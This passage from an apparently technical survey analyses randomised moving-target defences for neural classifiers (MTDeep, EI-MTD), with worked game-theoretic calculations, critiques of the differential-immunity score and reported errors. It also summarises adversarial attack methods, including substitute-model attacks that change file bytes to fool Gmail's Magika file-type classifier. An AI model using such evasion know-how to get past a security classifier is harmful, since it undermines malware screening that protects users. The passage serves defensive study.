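$$\Big(1-\sum_l p_l\Big)\sum_n x_n c_n + \sum_l p_l\, w_l, \qquad w_l \le \sum_n x_n\, a_{n,u}\;\text{ for every } u \in U_l.$$

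This is still a linear programme, with one unknown $w_l$ for each type. (Like the earlier reduction, this is derived here from the form of the payoffs.)

The game becomes hard to solve when the attacker types want different things. Suppose one attacker wants any error, while another wants a cheque reader to mistake a 1 for a 9. The second attacker chooses the attack that most often produces that mistake, even if another attack would cause more errors overall. The defender may be able to steer this attacker towards a less harmful attack, as in the example with costs. But probabilities that work well against one type may work badly against another, so the defender has to find the ones that work best overall.

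The number of combinations of responses grows exponentially with the number of types. If each type has six attacks, three types have 216 combinations and ten types have about 60 million, so solving one linear programme per combination soon becomes impractical. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best commitment in a Bayesian game is NP-hard in general. An algorithm whose running time grew only polynomially with the size of the game would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

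If the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, the defender needs a payoff for each attacker type that holds against every attack, and a linear programme can impose all of these conditions at once. Otherwise, the defender wants each type to choose whichever attack works out best for the defender, and DOBSS uses whole-number unknowns to represent that choice.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so moderately large games can still be manageable. DOBSS treats each type's choice separately, so ten types with six attacks need 60 yes-or-no unknowns instead of a table with 60 million columns. The solver may still have to search many combinations, but it can discard any group shown to be no better than the best solution found so far. Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on patrol games using an ordinary desktop computer. With two houses and fourteen types of robber, it took less than 0.1 seconds,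 while the older method of solving every linear programme separately took about 1,000 seconds. With four houses, the older method could handle only five types within half an hour, but DOBSS solved games with fourteen types within 400 seconds.

MTDeep as published uses none of this capacity, because it has only one type of adversary.

### False alarms and random thresholds

MTDeep answers every input, including those from attackers. Sengupta and colleagues reject using a separate classifier to detect altered pictures, because an attacker could fool it too. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a defender who uses a detector but randomises it.

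Their defender observes a user's behaviour, such as the number of connections the user opens, and decides whether to flag the user as an attacker. With probability α the user really is one. The attacker chooses a behaviour $v$, which brings a reward $R(v)$, and loses $c_d$ if the defender flags it. Ordinary users show each behaviour with a known frequency $P(v)$, and flagging one of them costs the defender $c_{fa}$. If $F_n$ is the share of ordinary users that detection rule $n$ flags, the defender's average payoff, up to a constant factor, is

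$$-\alpha\,\big(\text{attacker's payoff}\big) \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,c_{fa}\,F_n.$$

The zero-sum reduction still holds when false alarms hurt the defender without helping the attacker, because $F_n$, like clean accuracy, depends only on the rule that the defender uses. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that their game has the same best responses as a zero-sum game, and a single linear programme finds the defender's strategy.

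With 20 behaviours, there are more than a million possible detection rules, each flagging a different set of behaviours. Dritsoula and colleagues show that the defender loses nothing by using only threshold rules, which flag every behaviour whose reward to the attacker is at or above some level. With 20 behaviours, there are at most 21 such rules. The proof starts from the fact that the defender's choice affects the players' payoffs only through the probability of flagging each behaviour. In equilibrium, this probability never falls as the reward rises, except in some special cases involving behaviours that ordinary users never show. Choosing a threshold at random can produce any set of flagging probabilities that never falls as the reward rises.

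The solution also gives a simple formula for the probabilities. List the possible rewards in increasing order as $r_1, r_2, \dots$ The defender randomises over a range of thresholds at the upper end of the list. Except at the ends of that range, the probability of setting the threshold at $r_i$ is

$$x_i = \frac{r_i - r_{i-1}}{c_d}.$$

Suppose two neighbouring rewards are 2 and 5, and the penalty for getting caught is 10. The defender sets the threshold at 5 with probability 0.3. An attacker who moves from the smaller reward to the larger gains 3 but is 30 percentage points more likely to be caught, which adds an expected loss of 3. The attacker is therefore indifferent between the two.

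The attacker, for their part, imitates ordinary users. Among the high-reward behaviours, again leaving aside the ends of the range, the attacker chooses reward $r_i$ with probability

$$y_i = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\,P(r_i),$$

where $P(r_i)$ is the share of ordinary users whose behaviour carries that reward. At this rate, the expected benefit of catching attackers exactly equals the expected cost of false alarms, so the defender has no reason to prefer flagging a behaviour or letting it pass.

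These results depend on strong assumptions. The attacker must keep the reward even after being caught, which fits a malicious app that earns money before its removal but not a spam message that the recipient never sees. The defender must also gain as much from catching an attacker as the attacker loses, and this amount must be the same for every attack. Dritsoula and colleagues give tax fraud as an exception, since the fine usually depends on how much income the taxpayer hid.

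The game allows the damage from an attack to differ from the attacker's reward. This leaves the equilibrium strategies unchanged, because the difference depends only on the attack, which the defender cannot influence when both players move simultaneously. A defender who commits first can influence the attack, and might do better by steering the attacker towards attacks that bring a good reward but do little damage. The zero-sum solution does not account for this possibility.

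## A three-model example, solved by hand

MTDeep's MNIST game has three networks and three attacks, few enough that a reader can solve its linear programme with pencil and paper. The networks are a convolutional network (CNN), which scans the picture with small filters, a multilayer perceptron, which connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer, and a recurrent network, which reads the picture as a sequence. Sengupta and colleagues give the defender these payoffs, in per cent:

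| Network that answers | Clean accuracy | CNN attack | Perceptron attack | Recurrent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1 | 11.63 | 47.54 | 74.65 |
| Perceptron | 98.3 | 36.37 | 1.96 | 38.10 |
| Recurrent network | 98.7 | 35.72 | 24.08 | 9.65 |

Each attack does the most damage to the network it was built for, but the attacks transfer unevenly. The recurrent attack leaves the CNN with almost 75% accuracy, while the CNN attack reduces both other networks to about 36%. No network gets more than 36.37% against the CNN attack, so no mix of them can either.

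Sengupta and colleagues plot the defender's payoff for every α but give numbers only for α = 0 and α = 1. The thresholds and mixes for the values in between are calculated from their tables.

### When a second network is worth adding

At α = 0 the defender always uses the CNN, because it is the most accurate on clean digits. An attacker would then use the CNN attack and leave the defender with 11.63% accuracy.

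Suppose the defender moves a small share $s$ of the inputs to the recurrent network. Clean accuracy falls by $0.4s$ points, and accuracy under the CNN attack rises by $(35.72 - 11.63)s = 24.09s$ points. The move pays if

$$\alpha \cdot 24.09 > (1-\alpha)\cdot 0.4, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \alpha > \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 24.09} \approx 1.6\%.$$

The same reasoning works for any lone model $i$ and any possible partner $j$. If $u$ is the worst attack on $i$, then $j$ should join when

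$$\alpha > \frac{c_i - c_j}{(c_i - c_j) + (a_{j,u} - a_{i,u})}.$$

The numerator is the clean accuracy the defender gives up, and the second term of the denominator is the accuracy regained under attack. In the earlier two-model game with the weaker second model, the rule gives 20/(20 + 80) = 0.2, the threshold found there. The rule assumes that $j$ is less accurate than $i$ on clean inputs and more accurate against $u$. A model that is less accurate than $i$ in both cases can't be the first one added.

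For the perceptron the rule gives 0.8/(0.8 + 24.74), or about 3.1%, so the recurrent network joins first. The perceptron does not join at 3.1%, because by that point the recurrent network has joined the CNN and provides most of the protection against the CNN attack.

These thresholds are less precise than they look. The gap of 0.4 points between the CNN and the recurrent network is only 40 of the 10,000 test digits. If the gap were 20 digits, the threshold would be about 0.8% instead of 1.6%.

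In the ImageNet game, ResNet-152 is the most accurate network and GoogLeNet is the first to join it. The threshold is 5.4% with the table as published and 6.2% with its labels corrected. The threshold is higher than in the MNIST game mainly because GoogLeNet is 2.2 points less accurate than ResNet-152 on clean pictures.

### How much of each network to use

Above 1.6%, the defender still has to decide how large the recurrent network's share should be. Call it $h$, with the CNN answering the rest. The CNN attack leaves an accuracy of $11.63 + 24.09h$, which rises with $h$, and the recurrent attack leaves $74.65 - 65.00h$, which falls. They are equal when

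$$h = \frac{63.02}{89.09} \approx 0.707,$$

and the defender then keeps 28.7% against either one. Below that share, every extra input sent to the recurrent network brings the same net benefit, so the defender has no reason to stop early. Above it, the recurrent attack becomes the stronger one, and increasing $h$ lowers accuracy for customers and under attack alike. The best share therefore jumps from zero to 0.707 at the threshold. The perceptron attack leaves 30.9% against this mix, which makes it the attacker's worst option.

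The defender can gain a little more by bringing in the perceptron. This reduces the damage from the CNN and recurrent attacks but makes the perceptron attack stronger, and the gain ends when all three attacks are equally good. Writing $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ for the shares of the CNN, the perceptron and the recurrent network, the conditions are

$$
\begin{aligned}
11.63x_1 + 36.37x_2 + 35.72x_3 &= w\\
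47.54x_1 + 1.96x_2 + 24.08x_3 &= w\\
74.65x_1 + 38.10x_2 + 9.65x_3 &= w\\
x_1 + x_2 + x_3 &= 1.
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting the second and third lines from the first removes $w$ and gives $x_2 = 0.221x_1$ and $x_3 = 2.432x_1$. Since the shares must add up to 1, they are 0.274, 0.060 and 0.666. Sengupta and colleagues report (0.274, 0.061, 0.665) for α = 1, which is the same mix apart from rounding. The accuracy under attack, $w$, is 29.2%, so the error rate calculated from the table is 70.8% of altered digits. They report 70%.

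Compared with the mix of two networks, the full mix gains 0.49 points under attack and loses 0.03 points on clean digits. The entry rule also applies to comparisons between two mixes, and here it gives a threshold of 0.03/(0.03 + 0.49), or 6.0% using the unrounded inputs.

To check that nothing beats the full mix at α = 100%, suppose the attacker also randomises, using the CNN attack about 63% of the time, the perceptron attack 22% and the recurrent attack 15%. Every network then has an accuracy of 29.2%, so no mix of them can do better. For a fixed mix, the defender's payoff is linear in α. Since the full mix is at least as good as any other at α = 6% and at α = 100%, it is also at least as good everywhere in between.

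| Attacker share α | CNN | Perceptron | Recurrent network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 99.1 | 11.6 |
| 1.6% to 6.0% | 29.3% | 0 | 70.7% | 98.8 | 28.7 |
| Above 6.0% | 27.4% | 6.0% | 66.6% | 98.8 | 29.2 |

The perceptron contributes very little. A defender who never trained it would lose half a point when every input is an attack, and less otherwise. They would also have one fewer network to keep in memory.

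The game can be solved by hand because only a limited number of mixes need to be checked. Raghavan's *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* gives a theorem by Shapley and Snow about optimal strategies that are not averages of other optimal strategies. Each can be found by choosing equal numbers of rows and columns from the payoff table and making the payoffs equal across the chosen columns. A table of three networks by three attacks has 19 such selections. The ImageNet table has 923, so that game is better solved by computer.

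### Equal payoffs, not equal shares

The full mix picks the recurrent network two times in three, so an attacker who always guesses that network is right that often. An even draw would be better if the aim were to make the choice as unpredictable as possible, since any guess would then be right only one time in three.

But an even draw is less secure. The CNN attack leaves 27.9% accuracy against it, the recurrent attack 40.8% and the perceptron attack 24.5%. The attacker picks the perceptron attack, since a third of the inputs now go to a network that this attack defeats 98% of the time. With the full mix, the attacker can guess the network correctly more often but gains nothing from it, because the attack built for the recurrent network works no better than the other two.

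Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, illustrate the principle with a simple game. One player hides either one coin in the left hand or two in the right, and the other chooses a hand and keeps whatever is in it. A chooser who picks each hand half the time wins half a coin on average if the hider always uses the left. Picking the left hand two-thirds of the time wins two-thirds of a coin on average, whichever hand the hider uses. The chooser does better by favouring the hand with the smaller prize because the hider then has no safer hand to use.

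They also prove more generally that two strategies in a zero-sum game are optimal exactly when every option a player uses gives that player the same payoff against the other's strategy, and no unused option gives a better one. The mix of two networks meets this condition if the defender has only those two. The CNN and recurrent attacks are equally good for the attacker, who leaves the perceptron attack unused because it is worse.

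The uneven shares depend on the attacker having to choose one attack method for all pictures. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) proved in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that when the attacker can alter each picture differently, a defender with two models does best either by choosing each with equal probability or by always using the same one.

Most of the improvement in this game comes from randomising at all. When every input is an attack, moving from the CNN alone to an even draw raises accuracy from 11.6% to 24.5%, and choosing the shares optimally adds another 4.6 points. For customers, the even draw is 98.7% accurate, which is the average of the three clean accuracies. Sengupta and colleagues report 98.2%, which can't be right, because even the least accurate of the three networks is 98.3% accurate.

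### Making α matter

The attacker share hardly affects the solution of this game, because the networks are almost equally accurate on clean digits, while the recurrent network is 24 points more accurate than the CNN against the CNN attack. Even a small amount of attack traffic therefore justifies randomising. If α also reflects how serious the errors are, the full mix becomes the best choice at an even lower attack share. With attacks at 1% of inputs, it is best once an error under attack counts about 6.4 times as much as an ordinary one.

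A less accurate backup network changes this. Keep only the CNN and the recurrent network, and suppose the latter had a clean accuracy of 88.7%, ten points lower, with the same accuracy under attack. (If the perceptron stayed in the game, it would simply take the recurrent network's place as the first to join, at 3.1%.) The entry rule now gives

$$\frac{10.4}{10.4 + 24.09} \approx 30\%.$$

A defender who expects one input in five to be an attack should now use the CNN alone, whereas with the original numbers it was better to mix at almost any level of attack. When attacks make up more than 30% of inputs, the defender should mix with the same shares as before, 0.293 and 0.707, because these depend only on the accuracies under attack. However, customers now get 91.7% accuracy instead of 98.8%.

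The example is somewhat artificial, because a network that lost ten points on clean digits would probably also lose some accuracy on altered ones, which would raise the threshold further. If its accuracy against the CNN attack fell in the same proportion, from 35.7% to 32.1%, the threshold would be about 34%.

### The cost of a wrong α

The defender must choose the shares before knowing how many attacks there will be. The next table shows the average accuracy over all inputs for four ways of using the original networks, assuming the attacker always chooses the best response.

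| True share of attacks | CNN alone | CNN and recurrent network | Full mix | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 |
| 1% | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| 5% | 94.7 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.0 |
| 10% | 90.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| 30% | 72.9 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 76.4 |
| 100% | 11.6 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 24.5 |

A defender who expects no attacks and uses the CNN alone loses 5 points if 30% of the inputs turn out to be attacks. A defender who expects attacks and uses the full mix loses 0.3 points if none come. The CNN alone is better than the full mix only if attacks make up less than about 1.8% of inputs, and then by at most 0.3 points. A defender with no good estimate of α should therefore use the full mix, at least against these three attacks.

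The even draw is also a tolerable choice here. It beats the CNN alone once attacks exceed about 3% of inputs, and at 10% it is only half a point behind the best mix. The gap grows to 1.5 points when attacks make up 30% of inputs.

In the version with the less accurate recurrent network, the losses from the two possible mistakes are closer in size. A defender who mixes the two networks when there are no attacks loses 7.4 points. Using the CNN alone loses as much only when about 60% of inputs are attacked. If the true share is 10%, mixing loses 4.9 points compared with using the CNN alone, so the defender would need a reasonable estimate of α before deciding to randomise.

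## How far an attack on one model carries to the others

A random draw protects a service only if attacks work better on some of its models than on others. An attack $u$ fools the mix at the rate $\sum_n x_n e_{n,u}$, the average of its fooling rates against the individual models, weighted by the defender's probabilities. If it fools every model equally often, the average is the same whatever probabilities the defender chooses. A defender who faces only such attacks gains nothing by randomising and does best to use the model with the highest clean accuracy.

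Real attacks usually transfer in part. Suppose the defender has $N$ equally good models, and each attack fools its target model at a rate $d$ and every other model at a lower rate $t$. An even draw is then the best mix, and each attack fools it at the rate

$$t + \frac{d-t}{N}.$$

With $d$ at 90% and $t$ at 40%, the fooling rate is 65% with two models, 50% with five and 45% with ten. It never falls below 40%, however many models the defender adds. After the first few models, the defender gains more by reducing transfer than by adding another model of the same kind.

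The most resistant model sets a similar limit in uneven tables. In MTDeep's MNIST game, the CNN attack fools every mix at least 63.6% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the CNN alone. So no mix could gain more than 24.7 points over the CNN, and the optimal mix gains 17.6.

### Differential immunity

Sengupta and colleagues summarise transfer across a whole set of networks in one number, differential immunity. For each attack $u$, let $h_u$ be its highest fooling rate against any network in the set and $l_u$ its lowest, both in per cent. The score is then

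$$\delta = \min_u \frac{h_u - l_u + 1}{h_u + 1}.$$

The fraction is close to 1 if the attack defeats one network and barely affects another, and close to 0 if it fools all of them often and about equally. The set's score is the lowest fraction for any attack. The formula can also take this form:

$$\delta = 1 - \max_u \frac{l_u}{h_u + 1}.$$

Ignoring the 1 added to prevent division by zero, the subtracted fraction is the share of an attack's highest success rate that remains against the most resistant network. In slides from 2019, Sengupta and colleagues therefore describe δ as a measure of worst-case transferability.

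These are the calculations for the MNIST networks:

| Attack | Highest fooling rate | Lowest fooling rate | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.37 | 63.63 | 25.74 / 89.37 = 0.29 |
| Perceptron | 98.04 | 52.46 | 46.58 / 99.04 = 0.47 |
| Recurrent | 90.35 | 25.35 | 66.00 / 91.35 = 0.72 |

The lowest fraction is 0.29, which is the value that Sengupta and colleagues report.

The reported score for the ImageNet networks is 0.34, but the printed table gives 0.40. Correcting the table's swapped labels lowers the score to 0.30, because the VGG-16 attack then fools even the most resistant network 55.8% of the time. The correction has much less effect on the defender's optimal mix, which the best attack fools 58.1% of the time with the printed table and 58.9% with the corrected one.

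### Where the score misleads

The next table compares δ with the outcome of the game in five small examples. Each pair of brackets contains one attack's fooling rates against the defender's models, in order. The last two columns give the fooling rate of the attacker's best attack.

| Attacks | δ | Against the best single model | Against the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (90, 10) and (10, 90) | 0.89 | 90 | 50 |
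| (90, 10), (10, 90) and (20, 20) | 0.05 | 90 | 50 |
| (90, 10) and (90, 10) | 0.89 | 10 | 10 |
| (50, 50) | 0.02 | 50 | 50 |
| (50, 50, 100) | 0.50 | 50 | 50 |

The first example is close to ideal for randomising. The second adds a weak attack that fools both models 20% of the time. Its fraction is 1/21, so δ falls from 0.89 to 0.05. The attacker would never use this attack, because either of the others fools the even draw 50% of the time, so the defender's best mix and the value of the game stay the same.

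In the third example, δ is as high as in the first, but randomising does not help because the second model resists both attacks better. Randomising helps only when different models resist different attacks, and the formula does not account for which model resists which attack.

The last two examples show that a useless model can improve the score. Adding a third model that fails on every altered input raises δ from 0.02 to 0.50, although the defender should never use it. Adding a model can't reduce δ, because it can only raise an attack's highest fooling rate or lower its lowest one. Adding attacks can only lower δ. Scores are therefore hard to compare between sets with different numbers of models or attacks.

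The weak-attack problem also occurs in MTDeep's own data. In the experiment with digit classifiers trained on altered pictures, δ is only 0.41 because of one attack, the fast gradient sign method applied to the CNN, which fools no network more than 5.8% of the time. Without that attack, δ would be 0.76, but the best mix would still be fooled about 16% of the time, because that rate depends on two stronger attacks.

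According to the 2019 slides, higher differential immunity (δ) brings larger gains in security. The digit experiments in the 2017 paper don't support this. With ordinary training, δ is 0.29 and the optimal mix improves on the best single network by 17.6 points. With the hardened networks, δ is 0.41 and the improvement is only 4 points. The hardened networks leave less room for improvement, but the relative gain is no larger either, since mixing removes about a fifth of the errors in both cases.

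The slides also report that δ rose after ensemble adversarial training, in which the networks in a set supply altered pictures for training one another, and raise the question of why. Part of the rise may come from how δ is calculated. If an attack fools every network $e$ percent of the time, its fraction is $1/(e+1)$. This is 0.02 when $e$ is 50, but 0.17 when $e$ is 5 and 0.5 when $e$ is 1. Training that makes all the networks more robust can therefore raise δ even if the remaining attacks transfer perfectly.

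Qian and colleagues use the same fraction in EI-MTD but leave out the minimum over attacks, so each substitute model gets its own score. In their table for projected gradient descent, the scores range from 0.30 for VGG-13 to 0.43 for ShuffleNetV2-1.0. Taking the minimum would assign VGG-13's score to the whole set, although VGG-13 is the least effective of the five substitutes against a defender that picks each model with equal probability.

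A low δ means that some attack affects all the models about equally, but it doesn't show whether an attacker would use that attack. The value of the game is a better guide because it is the payoff the defender would get. Attacks the adversary would not choose and models the defender would not use have no effect on it. Computing it requires the same table of fooling rates as δ, plus the clean accuracies and a small linear programme. To decide whether another model is worth adding, the designer can compare the game's value with and without it. Like δ, though, the value depends on which attacks the table includes.

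### Building models that fail differently

MTDeep relies on networks with different architectures, but attacks still carry over between them. With the ImageNet labels corrected, the pattern computed for GoogLeNet fools the other five networks only 39% to 46% of the time. The patterns for VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have similar designs, each fool the other network about 73% of the time. The VGG-16 pattern also fools the remaining four networks 56% to 63% of the time. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that different architectures provide only weak immunity. Citing Szegedy and colleagues, they add that training the networks on separate parts of the data does not seem to help either.

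Another method starts from a single trained network. In *MorphStrata*, Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026) apply it to models that forecast time series such as electricity use. They make several copies of a network, add random noise to the weights of one component in each copy, and retrain the copies on altered inputs. For each forecast, they average the outputs of some randomly chosen copies.

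They report that the defence worked better when the copies' weights were further apart, but the evidence is thin. The household appliances dataset was the only one of their three real datasets on which their method's copies were consistently further apart than copies with noise in every component, by 9% to 34%. It was also the only one on which their method had the lowest error in every test. Distance between weights is also an indirect measure, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights without changing its outputs.

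Designers can also target the gradients that attackers use. If the same change to a picture raises two networks' losses, an attack on one will probably work on the other. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) trained networks whose losses do not rise together, to defend against attackers who craft examples on a substitute model. EI-MTD uses a similar idea for its six compact networks.

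### Training with a penalty on similar gradients

Qian and colleagues train a large network, ResNet-101, on both clean and altered pictures. This teacher then supplies soft labels for training the compact networks. A soft label gives a probability for every category, so a picture might be labelled 80% cat and 15% fox. The teacher divides its raw scores by a temperature, $T$, before converting them to probabilities, so a higher temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly.

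The compact networks train together on one loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} T^2 J_i(z, \tilde y) \;+\; \lambda \cdot \max_{i \ne j}\, \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{|g_i|\,|g_j|}, \qquad g_i = \nabla_z J_i(z, \tilde y).$$

$K$ is the number of networks, $z$ is the picture and $\tilde y$ is the teacher's soft label. $J_i$ measures how far network $i$'s answer is from the soft label, so the first term trains every network to imitate the teacher. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the smaller training signal at higher temperatures.

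In the second term, $g_i$ is the gradient of network $i$'s loss with respect to the picture, the same gradient that the fast gradient sign method uses. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The penalty is the highest similarity between any two networks' gradients, and λ sets its weight relative to imitating the teacher.

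A maximum is awkward for gradient-based training because its gradient changes abruptly when a different pair becomes the most similar. Qian and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the similarities. The approximation is loose here because similarities lie between −1 and 1. Their exponentials differ by a factor of at most 7.4, so the penalty acts on all 15 pairs of networks, not just the most similar.

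Geometry also limits how far apart the penalty can push the gradients. Two gradients can point in exactly opposite directions, but with six, the lowest cosine similarity that every pair can share is −0.2, which is close to a right angle.

Raising λ from 0 to 1 at a temperature of 10 increased both δ and accuracy under attack. Setting λ to 0 only removes the penalty, so the networks still have different architectures, although Qian and colleagues treat them as identical. Raising the temperature also increased both measures, which they attribute to the networks becoming more like the robust teacher. Some of the improvement may come from better individual networks, so the link between δ and accuracy does not isolate the effect of diversity.

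The trained networks still share many weaknesses. Examples crafted on MobileNetV2-1.0 with projected gradient descent fool even the network most resistant to them 47.2% of the time, so no mix of the networks can have a worst-case fooling rate below 47.2%.

Two networks with dissimilar gradients can still fail on the same pictures. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to one picture, and a larger change may fool both networks even if their gradients are opposite. Small changes can also harm both unless the gradients are exactly opposite. If the two gradients have equal length and are at right angles, a step midway between them raises each network's loss about 71% as fast as an equal step along that network's own gradient. Tests that attack one network at a time miss this direction, so the penalty can improve the measured results without removing the weakness.

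### Transfer in a production system

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested several ways of reducing transfer on Magika, a classifier that Gmail uses to identify the type of an attached file and send it to a suitable malware scanner. An attacker who makes Magika mistake a PDF for another file type may avoid the PDF scanner. Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file, and the attack uses the network's gradients to choose a few of them to change. The researchers used 1,130 files, ten for each of 113 file types.

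Google had published the model that Gmail was using, so an attacker could target it directly. Direct attacks that changed ten bytes succeeded on 90% of files. The simplest defence is to retrain the model with a new random seed, which changes its starting weights and the order of its training data, and keep the new version private. An attacker with one such substitute model then succeeded 35% of the time.

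However, the attacker can train more substitutes and craft each altered file to fool all of them at once. The attack's success rose as the attacker added substitutes, and approached that of a direct attack. The attacker needs only similar training data and enough computing power, not access to the private model.

These results suggest how much randomising between two retrained models might help. If each attack fools its target 90% of the time and the other model 35%, choosing between the models with equal probability lowers the fooling rate from 90% to 62.5%, with a respectable δ of 0.62. This calculation includes only attacks on one model at a time. An attack on both at once would probably do much better, since attacks on several substitutes worked well even against a model the attacker did not have.

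Other kinds of variety gave similarly limited protection. A private model with a different architecture was harder to fool using a single substitute, but attacks transferred better when the attacker trained substitutes with varied architectures. Nasr and colleagues also changed which bytes the private model reads and kept the positions secret. Attackers with up to 4,096 substitutes still raised their success rate above 90%.

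They also tested a version of the gradient penalty that Hong, Carlini and Kurakin proposed in 2023. They fine-tuned the public model so that its gradients had a low cosine similarity to the private model's. This reduced transfer without much loss of accuracy. But when the attacker trained more models with the same penalty, the number of bytes the attacker needed for a 90% success rate fell sharply. This is probably the most relevant test of EI-MTD's training method, although it concerns files instead of pictures and one private model instead of a random draw.

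Scrambling each file's bytes with a secret key worked better. The defence applies one round of the AES cipher before the network reads the file. Nasr and colleagues tested it against an attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys. They report that even a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has since deployed the defence in Gmail.

Attacks transfer poorly between models with different keys, so such models might be good ones to randomise among. But this result applies to an attacker who doesn't know the key, while MTDeep's adversary has copies of every model. Nasr and colleagues are also unsure whether the method would work on harder tasks. Adding rounds to the cipher already reduced Magika's accuracy considerably.

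### Why transfer rates differ

Papers differ widely on how common transfer is. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) argues against assuming that attacks transfer, and recommends drawing a model at random for each query. *DeepMTD* (2021) describes a defence for cameras and other embedded vision systems that relies on "minor transferability" between models. Both views can fit the same models because the result depends on how much effort the attacker makes, as with the 35% and near-direct success rates for Magika.

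Transfer also depends on the size of the change. The 2018 paper reports that an ensemble gives nearly perfect protection when the attack budget is low. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiment, a moderately larger distortion took transfer from occasional to almost certain. A defender who fills a payoff table using small changes may therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of randomising.

Transfer also depends on the model the attacker uses to craft the examples. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) covers 36 adversarially trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Attacks crafted on these models transferred much better than attacks crafted on models with standard training.

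When an adversary has copies of all the models, hardening one network may make direct attacks on it less effective but also make it a better source of attacks on the others. One case among MTDeep's hardened digit classifiers fits this pattern. The fast gradient sign attack designed against the recurrent network fools that network only 6.8% of the time but fools the perceptron 36.8% of the time.

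## What the built systems measured

Randomising can help when attacks transfer only partly between networks, and the payoff tables in the MTDeep and EI-MTD papers show by how much. Most of the papers' results appear to be calculated from these tables. The researchers measured how often each attack fools each network, then averaged those rates, weighted by the probability of choosing each network. This is sound because the choice of network does not depend on the picture, so a running service would reach the same accuracy apart from chance. But any error in a table carries through to the result, and the size of the gain depends heavily on what the researchers compare the mix with.

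### MTDeep on ImageNet

Sengupta and colleagues report that their ImageNet mix classifies 42% of pictures correctly when every input is an attack. The best single network, VGG-19, classifies 22% correctly. The next table adds an even draw and repeats the calculation with the swapped attack labels corrected. It also includes ResNet-152, which a defender would use if there were no attacks. All the numbers except the published mix and the figures for single networks are calculated here from the payoff table.

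| Defender's strategy | Accuracy under attack, table as published | Accuracy under attack, labels corrected | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 alone | 16.0 | 16.0 | 95.5 |
| VGG-19 alone | 22.2 | 22.2 | 92.5 |
| Even draw among all six | 35.4 | 34.9 | 91.7 |
| Published mix | 41.9 | 35.3 | 91.7 |
| Best mix for the corrected table | 38.1 | 41.1 | 91.5 |

In the published table, the mix is almost 20 points better than the best single network and 6.5 points better than an even draw. Its clean accuracy is 3.8 points lower than ResNet-152's, and so is the even draw's. The published MTDeep paper of 2019 puts the even draw about 4 points behind MTDeep at every α. That figure is right when there are no attackers, but too low when every input is an attack.

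Correcting the labels removes nearly all of the published mix's advantage over an even draw, leaving less than half a point. A defender with the right table could have gained about 6 points. A defender who uses the game needs accurate measurements first, whereas an even draw uses no table, so a labelling mistake can't make it worse.

The attacks in this experiment are also fairly mild. Sengupta and colleagues chose universal perturbations because computing a new perturbation for each ImageNet picture takes a lot of time and computing power. An attacker who did so would probably bring the accuracy below 42%.

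### MTDeep on small pictures

The 2019 paper tests stronger attacks on two sets of small images, the MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, which has ten categories of clothing. For each set, the defender has a CNN, a perceptron and a recurrent network. The attacker has nine attacks, because the researchers applied three methods to each network. The methods are the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point at which a network changes its answer. DeepFool attacks transferred less well than the others, probably because they depend on the exact position of one network's boundary.

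These are the accuracies when every input is an attack:

| Pictures | Single networks under the strongest attacks | Even draw | MTDeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | about 20% | 24% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3% | about 20% | 25% |

In their slides, Sengupta and colleagues report gains of 23.68 and 21.8 points over the best single network. Most of the gain comes from randomising at all, since picking each network with equal probability already reaches about 20%.

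The accuracies are low because the attacks transfer well. If an attack defeated one network completely and left the other two untouched, an even draw would be right 67% of the time. If the three networks are equally good and every attack always fools its target, an accuracy of 24% roughly means that each attack also fools each of the other two networks about 64% of the time.

### Networks hardened by training

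Sengupta and colleagues also tested whether randomising helps networks that already have some protection. For the 2017 version, they trained the three digit-recognition networks on pictures altered with the fast gradient sign method, then attacked the networks with the same method and with a slower attack by Carlini and Wagner, which ran for 1,000 steps per picture.

As the linear programme showed earlier, the 24% error rate that the MTDeep paper reports for its method, against 20% for the CNN alone, is probably that of an even draw. Just before giving that figure, the paper states that the even draw is worse than the CNN alone, which supports this reading. The solved mix uses the CNN 60% of the time and the perceptron 40%, and has an error rate of 16%.

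The corrected result is weak evidence too, because it comes from running the Carlini and Wagner attack on only 20 pictures. The attack fooled the CNN on four, the perceptron on two and the recurrent network on eight. With a sample that small, the CNN's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The mix's advantage of 4 points over the CNN amounts to less than one picture. If the perceptron had failed on two more, randomising would have gained nothing.

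Sengupta and colleagues do not say which network they used to compute this attack. If they computed it separately for each network, the figures come from three different altered versions of each picture. The attacker can submit only one of them, so the table would overstate what the attacker can do.

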